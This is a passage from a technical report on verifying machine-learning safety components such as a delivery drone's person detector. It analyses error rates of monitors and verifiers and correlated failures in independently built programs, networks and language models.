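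Developers often test such monitors by mixing images from two data sets and measuring how well the monitor separates them, which is a fair test of novelty detection. A buyer who wants a verifier should instead run the component and the monitor on labelled images and measure the share of the component's wrong answers that the monitor blocks. The false-reject rate is the share of right answers it blocks, whether or not the images are familiar. A stricter threshold tends to raise both rates, so a supplier should report both at the threshold the drone will use.

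### Physical plausibility rules

A rule can reject physically impossible outputs. SMIRK, the simulated braking system described earlier, rejects pedestrians in midair. Rules can also use conservation laws, such as those that apply to another VNN-COMP network, which predicts how to run a power grid. The net power at each point must equal the sum of the flows in the lines connected to it, and every line, generator and voltage must stay within its limits. The network's designers use these constraints in proofs before deployment, but a short program could check each prediction against them in operation.

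A useful rule for the drone might set a maximum speed for people. Suppose the component detects a person four metres inside the drop zone and a fifth of a second later outputs "clear". The person would have had to leave at 20 metres per second, faster than anyone can run, so the rule blocks the drop pending more images.

This rule catches the error when the component detects a person in one frame and misses them in the next. It can't catch the error if the component never detected the person, because an empty yard is physically possible. Plausibility rules typically produce false accepts in this way, since they pass any error that is consistent with the laws of physics. A false reject can come from a real but unusual event, or from an earlier mistake by the component. If the component briefly misclassified a garden statue as a person, the rule will block a safe drop.

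A limit of 3 metres per second would catch more lost detections, but it would also block the drop after a child has run out of the yard.

Engineers can verify the rule in the ordinary way, since it is a few lines of code with a written specification, but they need data to measure how well it works as a verifier. Replaying logs of safe deliveries gives the false-reject rate. To measure false accepts, engineers must replay the component's real errors and count how many the rule accepts. Inserting artificial errors is quicker but can make the rule look more effective than it is, because engineers tend to invent impossible errors, such as a person ten metres tall, while trained networks tend to make believable ones.

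### A second learned model

A second model can judge the same scene and compare its answer with the component's. Aslam and colleagues describe such a function monitor for a car, working in four steps:

1. One network finds objects in the camera image, and another finds objects in the lidar data. Each lists the type, size and distance of every object, with a time and a confidence.
2. A separate program uses the car's speed and steering angle to calculate the zone in which an object would matter.
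3. The monitor compares the two lists inside that zone, with tolerances that engineers set by experiment.
4. If the lists differ too much, the car switches to a fallback response, which need not be an emergency stop.

The monitor checks whether the camera and lidar networks list the same objects. If the camera network misses a cyclist and the lidar network detects him, the lists differ and the monitor reacts, though it cannot tell which network is wrong. If both networks miss him, the lists agree and the monitor accepts them, which is the typical false accept. Typical false rejects come from reflections that only the lidar network mistakes for objects, or from readings taken at slightly different moments.

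Aslam and colleagues tested the design on a model car in a laboratory and judged the results qualitatively. Such a test can show that the parts work together, but it doesn't measure error rates. Measuring them requires scenes with reliable labels that neither network has seen in training. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) includes this separation in its definition of a verification data set, which engineers produce independently of the training data and may extend with cases chosen to test a particular point.

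A second model's value as a verifier depends on how well it performs when the first model has made a mistake. Suppliers usually quote its standalone accuracy, which is a poor measure of this.

### Simulation and human review

Simulation lets engineers test a component in dangerous scenes without putting anyone at risk. They build a virtual yard with a person in it, render what the camera would record, pass that image to the component and check whether the drone holds on to its parcel. They can repeat this thousands of times with different light and clothing.

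A simulator contains only what somebody put into it. SMIRK's catalogue of pedestrians, for instance, had no wheelchair users. The rendering can also differ from a real camera image in ways that people hardly notice but that affect a network. These gaps produce false accepts when the virtual scene is easier than the real one, and false rejects when the component fails because of an artefact that no real camera would record.

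Proofs can have the same gap. One set of VNN-COMP problems concerns a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Real images have far too many pixels for a convenient proof, so the designers joined the controller to a second network that generates the image from four numbers: the aircraft's position, its heading and two that represent changes in the surroundings. Nine tools agreed on all 60 problems in the set. Their answers cover every image the generator can produce within the stated limits, but they do not cover a wet taxiway at dusk, for example, if the generator never produces one.

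The drone company could measure the gap with matched tests. It could stage 200 scenes in real yards with dummies, rebuild each scene in the simulator and compare the outcomes. A scene that the component passes in simulation but fails in the yard is a false accept by the simulator, and the reverse is a false reject. The result applies only to the kinds of scene that the company staged.

Human reviewers have knowledge that no simulator has, and may recognise a sleeping child under a blanket at once. But people share some weaknesses with cameras. Aslam and colleagues describe the 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a lorry with white sides against a bright sky and, by their account, the driver did not recognise it either. Poor visibility is only one possible reason the driver missed it, since a driver who has watched a system work for months may no longer be watching the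 road.

Reviewers find it hard to stay attentive when errors are rare, as they are for the drone. In 100,000 deliveries, the component outputs "clear" 95,080 times and is wrong in 20 of them. A reviewer who spent five seconds on each "clear" image would see, on average, one occupied yard in about six and a half hours of uninterrupted work. Someone who approved them all without looking would be right 99.98% of the time and might go weeks without hearing of a mistake.

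The company can measure a reviewer's false-accept rate much as Zhou and colleagues measured proof tools, by planting cases with known answers. It mixes photographs of occupied yards into the queue and counts how many the reviewer approves. The planted cases have to be rare, because if one image in 50 contains a person, the reviewer will expect to find people and look harder than in real work. The test will then underestimate the false-accept rate. The company should also compare reviewers who see the component's verdict with reviewers who don't, to measure how much they rely on it.

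### The verifiers compared

The entries below are typical cases, and a particular product may do better or worse.

| Verifier | Typical false accept | Typical false reject | Time needed | Shared with the component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Unsafe input outside the proved region, or a bug in the tool | True property that the tool cannot prove in time | Seconds to days before use; less than one sampling interval if run live | The written property and often the labels |
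| Unfamiliar-input monitor | Wrong answer on a familiar-looking image | Right answer on an unusual image | Usually a fraction of a second | Training data and camera |
| Plausibility rule | Error that is physically possible | Unusual but real event, or an earlier false detection | Almost none, unless it waits for more images | The component's own outputs |
| Second learned model | Object that both models miss | Phantom object or mismatched timing | About as long as the component | Often training data and labels; the sensor too, unless it has its own |
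| Simulation | Failure that the simulator cannot reproduce | Failure caused by unrealistic rendering | Hours to weeks before use | The designers' idea of what can happen |
| Human review | Rare error that a bored reviewer approves | Ambiguous but harmless image | Seconds or more per case | The image, and the verdict if the reviewer sees it |

### The number a buyer needs

Suppose two suppliers each offer the drone company a verifier for its "clear" answers. Both test their verifiers on the same 95,080 answers, 20 of which come from occupied yards.

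| Verifier | Overall accuracy | Occupied yards accepted, of 20 | Empty yards rejected, of 95,060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 99.98% | 20 | 0 |
| Supplier A | 99.88% | 18 | 95 |
| Supplier B | 98.0% | 4 | 1,901 |

A verifier that approves every drop would rank first on accuracy, because empty yards outnumber occupied ones by almost 5,000 to 1. Overall accuracy therefore measures almost entirely how rarely the verifier wastes a trip. The false-accept rate on occupied yards is 90% for supplier A and 20% for supplier B. In 100,000 deliveries, the drone would still drop 18 parcels on occupied yards with A's product and 4 with B's. B's product wastes about 119 trips for each dangerous drop prevented, and the company needs both error rates to decide whether that is acceptable.

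The 20% figure is imprecise, since 4 false accepts in 20 cases give a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 44%. By the zero-failure bound, showing that the rate is below 1% would take 300 occupied yards with no false accepts. These should be yards that the component wrongly called clear, because the verifier doesn't judge the others. Such yards occur in 20 of every 100,000 deliveries, so collecting 300 would take 1.5 million deliveries.

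A supplier will therefore want to stage the scenes, and the false-accept rate it measures will depend on the mix it chooses. Say it stages 150 yards with someone standing and 150 with someone lying down, and its verifier accepts none of the first group and 60 of the second. The supplier can truthfully report a false-accept rate of 20%. But three-quarters of the component's dangerous errors involve people lying down, so the expected rate is 30%. In the seaside town, where the share is about 95%, it would be 38%. Both estimates assume that the verifier does as well on the people the component missed as on the staged ones. If people who are hard for the component to detect are also hard for the verifier, the real rate will be higher.

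## Why separately built components fail together

Two teams develop components independently if neither influences the other's work. The components fail independently if a failure of one doesn't change the probability that the other fails. Engineers have often assumed that independent development guarantees independent failure. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, complained that builders of fault-tolerant systems used "independent" for both without distinguishing them. Two experiments, forty years apart, tested the assumption, one with programs written by students and one with programs written by AI coding agents. In both, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

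### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In N-version programming, several teams independently write a program from the same specification, a computer runs all the versions on each input, and the system acts on the majority answer. If three versions failed independently, each on one input in 1,000, the majority would be wrong on about three inputs in a million.

By the mid-1980s, engineers were using pairs of separately written programs in the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 and in railway signalling around Gothenburg. The aircraft's controls disconnected if the two outputs differed too much, and the railway's signals turned red if they disagreed. Neither safeguard would work if both programs made the same mistake. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes these systems and tests how often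 separately written programs make the same mistake.

Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The program has to check 15 conditions, most of them geometric, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and Knight and Leveson answered their questions by e-mail. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have led the students to remove the same faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

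Twenty-three of the programs were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that there would have been about 127 such inputs if the programs had failed independently.

The excess of shared failures is larger for bigger groups of programs. If the programs had failed independently at the rates Knight and Leveson published, the expected number of inputs on which three or more failed together would be about 0.5 in a million. The actual number was 704, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. Programs written at different universities also failed together. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a particular program from California failed on all of them too.

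Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved more than one program. One shared fault was in the test for whether three points lie on a straight line. One way to test this is to check whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these values. Because the rest of each program differed, the mistake made one program fail 231 times and another only 37 times. But whenever the second program failed, the first did too.

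A shared specification can cause shared faults, but Knight and Leveson did not think theirs had, because an earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities that they then corrected. They blamed the straight-line fault on a poor understanding of geometry. They also suggested that compilers and tests tend to catch slips that only one person makes but miss common misconceptions. If that is right, debugging makes each program more reliable, but a larger share of the faults that remain will also appear in other programs. Littlewood considered the same possibility for redundant systems in general and found little hard evidence either way.

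The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the students had worked as programmers for less than a year. Inexperience does not fully explain the shared faults, though, because the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several faults in common with other programs. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed their work. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it is useless.

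### Some inputs are harder than others

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out why independently developed programs fail together. They considered all the programs that programmers might write to one specification. The proportion of these programs that fail on input *x*, written θ(*x*), measures how hard that input is.

Two teams that work independently correspond to two independent random draws from this population. On a given input *x*, each version fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². A system in operation receives many different inputs, so the overall probabilities are averages over all inputs, weighted by how often each one occurs:

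P(one version fails) = E[θ]

P(both versions fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The last step only rearranges the definition of variance, Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])². An engineer who multiplies the two failure probabilities gets (E[θ])², and the variance is the error in that calculation. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs that ever occur are equally hard.

Suppose that θ is 0.1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. A single version fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Two versions fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, which is 100 times the independent figure of 0.000001. Other patterns of difficulty can give the same single failure rate with very different joint failure rates:

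| Difficulty of the inputs | One version fails | Both versions fail |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.001 on every input | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| θ = 0.1 on 1% of inputs, 0 elsewhere | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| θ = 1 on 0.1% of inputs, 0 elsewhere | 0.001 | 0.001 |

In the last row, the second version gives no extra protection because every version fails on the same inputs. A tester who measured only each version's own failure rate could not tell the three cases apart.

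The teams in this model work in complete isolation, and their versions fail independently on any one input. Across all inputs, however, the failures are dependent, because nobody knows in advance how hard the next input will be. When one version fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail too. In the middle row, the second version fails on one input in 1,000 overall, but on one in ten of the inputs where the first version fails.

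Littlewood compares this with two similar emergency cooling pumps, an example based on Hughes's model of hardware failure. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably harsh for pumps of that type, so the other is less likely to start than usual. In software, the harsh conditions might be an airliner landing in severe wind shear, which is harder to program for than level flight in calm air.

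The formula describes the average pair of programs, so individual pairs can differ from it. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, call the inputs on which a program fails its failure set. Two programs fail together only where their failure sets overlap. A buyer may be lucky and get two versions whose failure sets don't overlap, as Eckhardt and Lee acknowledged, but independent development alone gives no reason to expect this.

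Adding versions still helps in many cases, but less than it would if versions failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee tried a distribution of difficulty that they thought reasonable but had no data to support, in which the average version failed on about two inputs in 10,000. They needed 17 versions to bring the failure probability of a majority vote below one in a billion, whereas five would have been enough with independent failures.

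Majority voting can also make errors more likely. If 60% of possible versions fail on some input, a single version is wrong with probability 0.6, but a majority of three is wrong with probability 0.648. As more versions vote, the probability of a wrong majority approaches 1.

### Deliberate difference

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both teams draw from the same population, but two teams that use different methods draw from different populations. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (Baudry and Monperrus, 2014) credits Kelly and colleagues (1991) with distinguishing random diversity, where teams simply work separately, from enforced diversity, where somebody explicitly tries to obtain different algorithms or data structures.

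Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to this case. If θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) are the failure probabilities on input *x* for versions produced by methods A and B, then

P(both versions fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

A covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if inputs that are hard for method A tend to be hard for method B, and zero if the two difficulties are unrelated. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the versions then fail together less often than independent ones would.

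Suppose each method has θ = 0.1 on 1% of inputs and 0 elsewhere. If the same 1% is hard for both methods, the joint failure probability is again 0.0001. If entirely different inputs are hard for each, it is zero, which is lower than for independent versions. The versions do as well as independent ones only if at most one in 100 of the inputs that are hard for A are also hard for B. If half of them are, the versions fail together 50 times as often as independent ones would, which is still half the rate for two versions from the same method.

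*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes a negative covariance as unlikely in practice. It adds that the Eckhardt and Lee figure is then the worst case, so different methods should do no worse than separate teams using one method. This comparison makes sense only if the methods are about equally good, because pairing a version from the better method with one from a much less reliable method can produce more joint failures than pairing two versions from the better method. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for the best mix of methods in a two-out-of-three vote.

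### Forty-eight programs by coding agents

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision, have made it easy to produce many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used them to repeat Knight and Leveson's experiment. They paired five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with a range of models and asked each of the 23 resulting combinations to write the interceptor program in Pascal, Python and Rust. The agents received the original specification and 15 worked examples, but no suggestions about algorithms.

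Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Among the other 21, the agents failed to deliver the program in 12 cases, five programs crashed immediately, and four gave at least one wrong answer. The 48 programs that passed then ran on the same million random inputs, and 27 never failed.

Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. One very poor program makes this excess look smaller than the students' tenfold excess. It failed 10,469 times, so many of its failures would coincide with other programs' failures by chance. Without it, the expected number drops to about 31. For the 17 Rust programs alone, Ron and colleagues calculated that about 5 joint failures would occur under independence, but observed 419. Shape of Code recalculated the counts for each language and got slightly different numbers, which support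 the same conclusion.

Writing programs in different languages did not stop them from failing on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues calculated the correlation between the failures of each pair of programs. This correlation is undefined if either program never fails, which excluded 615 of the 761 pairs in different languages. Of the remaining 146, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs, while 40 had a correlation of zero or below. Using different agent systems may have helped slightly, since 87 of 158 measurable pairs from different systems had identical failures, compared with 34 of 52 from the same system.

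Most of the failures had the same cause. Two of the 15 conditions test whether three chosen points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A program should find the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many found the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. If two points are 10 units apart and the third is 1 unit to the side of their midpoint, a circle of radius 5 contains them all, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, a program with this error wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

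Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation is convincing for two other conditions, where the specification doesn't define how to compare an angle with a threshold when they are almost equal. The circle error looks more like the students' straight-line error, a geometry mistake that many programmers make independently. Besides working from the same specification, the agents used models that may share training text, and some of those models belong to the same families, as Ron and colleagues note.

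### What a majority vote gained

Ron and colleagues also formed all 17,296 groups of three from the 48 programs and took a majority vote in each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. They conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is useful even though the failures are not independent.

The program with 10,469 failures accounts for over half of all the failures by single programs, and without it the single-program average would be about 173. Much of the gain from voting therefore came from overruling one bad program. This helps if the buyer cannot tell which program is bad, but a longer acceptance test might have achieved the same benefit more cheaply. The program failed about once in 100 inputs, so it had a 12% chance of passing its 200 tests and would almost certainly have failed a test of 1,000.

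Voting reduced the shared failures much less. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs. The published totals are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on all of these inputs, since 5,406 of the possible groups contain at least two of those 18. If so, a randomly chosen program fails on an average of 157 of these inputs and a randomly chosen group on 131, a reduction of only a sixth. On all other inputs, voting reduces the average from about 230 failures to almost none.

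Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this. Voting removes nearly all failures on inputs where few programs fail, but a majority vote among three programs will often be wrong on inputs where 18 in 48 fail.

The result for any one group depends largely on chance. About 68% of the groups never failed, and nearly all the others failed on the same 419 inputs. Littlewood had concluded from the students' programs that even if engineers know what redundancy gains on average, they may not know what it has gained in the system they built. A randomly chosen single program had a 56% chance of never failing, so adding two programs and a vote raised the chance by only 12 percentage points. None of the 11 admitted programs by OpenAI Codex failed, so each did better on this test than the average group, but a buyer would have known this only after the million tests.

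The experiment covers a single problem, and each combination of agent, model and language had only one attempt, so another run would change the counts. It shows that voting can help even when failures are not independent, but engineers can't use its results to estimate the gain in another system.

### Learned components

The same reasoning applies to trained networks. Of all the networks that competent teams might train to find people in a drone's camera image, let θ(x) be the proportion that err on image *x*. If some images are harder than others, separately trained networks will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. The correlated failures that Gottschalk and colleagues measured in pairs of image classifiers fit this pattern.

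Labels take over much of the role of the written specification. If several teams buy their training images from one supplier whose staff label wheelchair users as "other", θ will be high on images of wheelchair users, however different the networks are. It may well exceed one half, and then a majority vote among several networks will be wrong on those images more often than a single network. Teams that label their own images can still share the error if they follow the same labelling guide.

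Shared training data can cause joint failures even if every label is right. Two networks trained on the same public collection of street scenes will both lack training on whatever the collection leaves out. Pretrained parts create a closer link, because developers often start from a published network already trained on a large set of general images, then train it further for their own task. Two companies that have never been in contact may start from the same network and inherit the same blind spots. Their products are then not independent draws from the population, so the joint failure rate can be higher than E[θ²].

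Components with no shared history can still fail together when a scene is hard. If a hedge hides all but a person's foot, the image contains little for any network to detect. A different sensor may help, but the scene can be hard for that sensor too.

*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes a possible case of components failing together in tests of a self-driving golf cart. A learned detector looked for people and vehicles in the camera image, and a safety monitor used lidar to stop the cart for obstacles in the camera's blind spot. In the laboratory, the lidar either missed one such obstacle or measured its distance poorly, a problem that had not appeared in simulation. Bloomfield and colleagues had not established the cause, and the test room was much smaller than the cart's intended surroundings,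 so the incident can't be used to estimate a failure rate. But it shows that a monitor can fail on an obstacle it was meant to catch, even when it uses a different sensor from the detector.

In the drone example, the camera network misses 5 of 1,900 people who are standing or walking and 15 of 100 who are lying on the grass. Suppose a second team, working separately, trains a network with the same error rates, and that posture is the only thing that makes a person hard for both to see. The expected number of people whom both networks miss is

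1,900 × (5/1,900)² + 100 × (15/100)² ≈ 2.3

in 100,000 deliveries. Independent failures would give 0.2, so the real figure is about 11 times higher. Nearly all the joint failures involve people lying down.

The heat sensor from the earlier example also misses 20 of the 2,000 people. If it replaces the second network and misses one person in 100 whatever their posture, the covariance is zero and the expected number of joint failures is 0.2. The covariance is zero as long as at least one of the two devices is equally likely to miss every person.

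However, a heat sensor may fail to pick out a person when the lawn is about as warm as human skin, and people are more likely to lie on the grass on hot afternoons. If 15 of its 20 misses are therefore people lying down, the same split as for the camera network, the expected number of joint failures goes back to 2.3. An engineer who compared only the designs and training data would not find this common cause, because it comes from the weather.

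## Why agreement between related verifiers misleads

When several verifiers all approve the same yard, the drone company has some evidence that the yard is clear. The strength of that evidence depends on how often they would all approve a yard with somebody in it. Even a small shared cause of error can greatly increase that rate.

### Three verdicts of "clear"

Suppose that 1% of yards are occupied, half the rate used earlier, and that three verifiers each judge every yard. Each verifier wrongly passes 1% of the occupied yards and, to keep the arithmetic simple, never blocks an empty one.

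If the false accepts are independent, all three verifiers pass an occupied yard with a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each verifier's false accepts come from one cause that affects all three, such as a blanket that hides a sleeping person. This happens in one occupied yard in 1,000, and all the verifiers then fail together. In the other occupied yards they fail independently, each with a probability *q* of about 0.009, which keeps each verifier's total at 1%. For *n* verifiers,

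P(all n pass an occupied yard) = 0.001 + 0.999 × qⁿ

With three verifiers, the second term is less than one in a million, so the total is about one in a thousand. That is a thousand times what it would be if the verifiers' errors were independent, even though 90% of each verifier's false accepts are unrelated to the shared cause. A fourth verifier with the same weakness can only shrink the second term, which is already negligible.

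Bayes' rule turns these figures into the chance that a yard is occupied after every verifier has passed it. Before any verdict, the odds of an occupied yard are 1 to 99. Because the verifiers always pass empty yards, a unanimous "clear" changes the odds to

(1/99) × P(all n pass an occupied yard)

| Verifiers, all answering "clear" | Chance that the yard is occupied, if false accepts are independent | The same, if a tenth of them share a cause |
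|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 2 | 1 in 990,000 | 1 in 92,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 99 million | 1 in 99,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 10²² | 1 in 99,000 |

In ten million deliveries, 100,000 yards would be occupied. The company should expect to drop 0.1 parcels on those yards if the three verifiers are independent, and about 100 if they share the cause of error.

The second verifier is still worth adding. Out of a million occupied yards, the first verifier wrongly passes 10,000, and the second stops all but 1,081 of those. A third reduces that only to 1,001, and a fourth to 1,000. If the third verifier had the same 1% error rate but the blanket didn't affect it, only 11 would remain.

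The company will seldom know whether a shared cause exists. If its engineers think there is a 1% chance of one like the blanket, the expected rate of joint false accepts is about 11 in a million, eleven times the rate if the verifiers failed independently. They can therefore claim one in a million only if they are nearly certain that no such cause exists. Engineers can try to estimate the shared fraction from the failures that verifiers have in common. Joint failures need not have a single cause, because in Eckhardt and Lee's model they can occur when some inputs are harder than others.

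### The effective number of verifiers

Engineers and statisticians often summarise dependence as an effective number, meaning the number of independent verifiers that would give as much information as a correlated group. The usual formula comes from averaging. Suppose *n* instruments estimate the same quantity, each with an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

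σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

An average of *m* independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For example, ten networks might estimate the drone's height from the same image, each with a typical error of 1 metre and a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between the errors of any two. They are then equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent networks. Their average is typically wrong by 0.74 metres, compared with 0.32 metres for ten independent estimates. Adding more networks cannot raise the effective number above 1/ρ, which is 2 here. Averaging also does not remove a constant bias, so if every network puts the drone 2 metres too high, the average does too.

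The formula does not directly give the probability of a rare joint failure. In the blanket example, the correlation between any two verifiers' false accepts is only about 0.10, so the three have an effective number of 2.5. All three fail together with probability one in 1,000, but raising the 1% error rate to the power of 2.5 gives one in 100,000. With ten verifiers, the probability of joint failure is still one in 1,000, but the effective number is 5.3 and the same calculation gives about 3 in 100 billion.

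The shortcut fails because the variance of an average depends only on how the errors of each *pair* are related. A correlation of 0.10 means that any two verifiers both pass 1,081 of a million occupied yards. Those might be the same yards for every pair, so that all three verifiers fail on all 1,081, or there might be no yard on which all three fail. An effective number is therefore useful for judging how much averaging helps, but the company needs the joint failure rate to judge how often parcels will land on people.

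### When unanimity lowers confidence

In some cases, extra agreement between related verifiers stops adding confidence but doesn't reduce it. In others, it does reduce it. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) showed that confidence can fall as unanimous agreement grows if a hidden shared fault is possible.

Their main example is a police line-up. From an earlier experiment, they estimated that a witness picks the suspect 52% of the time if he is guilty and 13% of the time if he is innocent. They assumed that 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and that each witness at a biased line-up picks him 90% of the time whether he is guilty or not. Before any witness arrives, the chance that he is guilty is 50%.

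In this model, the chance of guilt is 79% after one identification and peaks at 94% after three, so no number of unanimous witnesses can bring it to 95%. It falls to 88% after five unanimous identifications and 59% after ten.

The reason is that ten witnesses at a fair line-up are very unlikely to all identify the suspect, even when the suspect is guilty. The probability is 0.52¹⁰, or about 0.14%, compared with 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, at a biased line-up. Ten unanimous identifications therefore suggest that the line-up was biased, in which case they are not evidence about guilt. If bias is rarer, confidence in guilt peaks later. With one biased line-up in 10,000, it peaks at five witnesses, but ten still provide less evidence than three.

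The 1% and 90% figures are assumptions, and the model allows only line-ups that are either fair or badly biased for every witness. Gunn and colleagues point out that in a similar example, if the faulty procedure still provided a little information, confidence would fall for a while and then rise again. The exact curve matters less than the mechanism, which requires only a fault that produces agreement more reliably than the truth does.

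This condition does not always hold. Verifiers that rarely block an empty yard will agree on almost every empty yard, so their unanimity is no reason for suspicion. Suppose instead that each verifier independently blocks 10% of empty yards by mistake and still wrongly passes 1% of occupied ones. In one delivery in 1,000, the camera feed freezes on an old picture of an empty lawn, and every verifier passes the yard. After two verdicts of "clear", the chance that the yard is occupied is about 1 in 73,000. After ten, it rises to about 1 in 35,000.

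With either two or ten verifiers, the drone drops a parcel on an occupied yard about ten times in a million deliveries, nearly always because the picture froze. But with ten verifiers it completes only about 35% of its deliveries, compared with 80% with two. The eight extra verifiers block many safe drops and hardly any dangerous ones, so a larger share of the remaining drops is dangerous.

Removing the shared fault works better than repeating the check. Gunn and colleagues give the example of cryptographic programs that test whether a large number is prime. Each round of a common test accepts a non-prime number with probability at most one in four, so 64 rounds should reduce the probability to at most 2⁻¹²⁸. But a memory error could alter the program so that it accepts every number. They estimated the chance of this at about 2⁻⁴² over a month of operation, and adding rounds cannot reduce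 the false-accept rate below that. Using memory with a simple error check, read ten times a second, would lower this limit to about 2⁻¹⁰⁸.

They also suggest that a decision-maker should suspect a fault when agreement exceeds some limit. Their precedent is an ancient Jewish court of 23 judges that acquitted a defendant if all of them voted to convict. The drone company could hardly adopt this rule, because good verifiers will agree on most empty yards and the drone would rarely deliver anything. Checking the time stamp on each picture would be simpler and would expose a frozen feed directly.

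### Shared errors in language models

Data on shared errors is unusually plentiful for language models because researchers can give hundreds of them the same questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analyzed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one covering 71 models and the other 349. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On the larger leaderboard, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

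Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, tended to agree more on their errors. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and design. A buyer who picks the two best models may therefore get a pair whose remaining mistakes are unusually similar. The comparison with random choice somewhat exaggerates the effect, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and an answer key can be wrong. Many of the questions that the best models still miss may have tempting wrong answers or errors in the key.

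Kim and colleagues also tested models as verifiers, using a strong model as a judge and counting another model's answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. The judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because when both models made the same mistake, the wrong answer counted as correct (a false accept, in the terms used here).

Pooling the judgments of related models also improves accuracy little. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), ten copies of a small model bet on which of two answers to a question was true, and the final price served as their joint verdict. That verdict was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy working alone. The difference is within the margin of error, so there is no evidence that the market improved accuracy.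 Accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% with anywhere from 5 to 40 copies.

Begin and colleagues trace part of the correlation to preference training, which teaches a model to favour the kinds of answer people prefer. In one family of models, this training raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80. So shared training can make models more alike even when it makes them slightly more accurate, as it did here.

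*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) examines numerical estimates, where errors in opposite directions can cancel. Fifteen models answered 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate roughly. Combining the estimates of 30 copies of one model reduced the error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single copy. If the copies' errors on each question had been independent and centred on the right answer, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

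The copies varied independently around their model's average answer to each question, but that average was usually wrong, and every copy shared it. Eckhardt and Lee's model describes the same pattern in programs.

Fortuna and Bertalanič then let the copies read each other's answers and revise their own. This reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but left the shared error practically unchanged. Someone who saw only the final answers might have trusted the team more because its members agreed closely, although it was hardly any more accurate. Teams that mixed five different models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams of copies of just one of them, but no mixture beat the most accurate model.

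In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), three models from different companies forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. Spiro reports that the three models are equivalent to about 1.3 independent models, but the formula, 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), gives about 1.2. The correlation overstates how far the models share mistakes, because an error here is the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who both give a coin toss a 50% chance of heads will have identical errors even though neither made a mistake.

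The effective numbers below all come from the same formula, using the published correlations.

| Group | Size | Correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model, two-answer questions | 10 | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Different models, two-answer questions | 10 | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| Copies of one model, numerical estimates | 30 | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Different models, numerical estimates | 30 | 0.59 | 1.7 |
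| Three companies' models, forecasts | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

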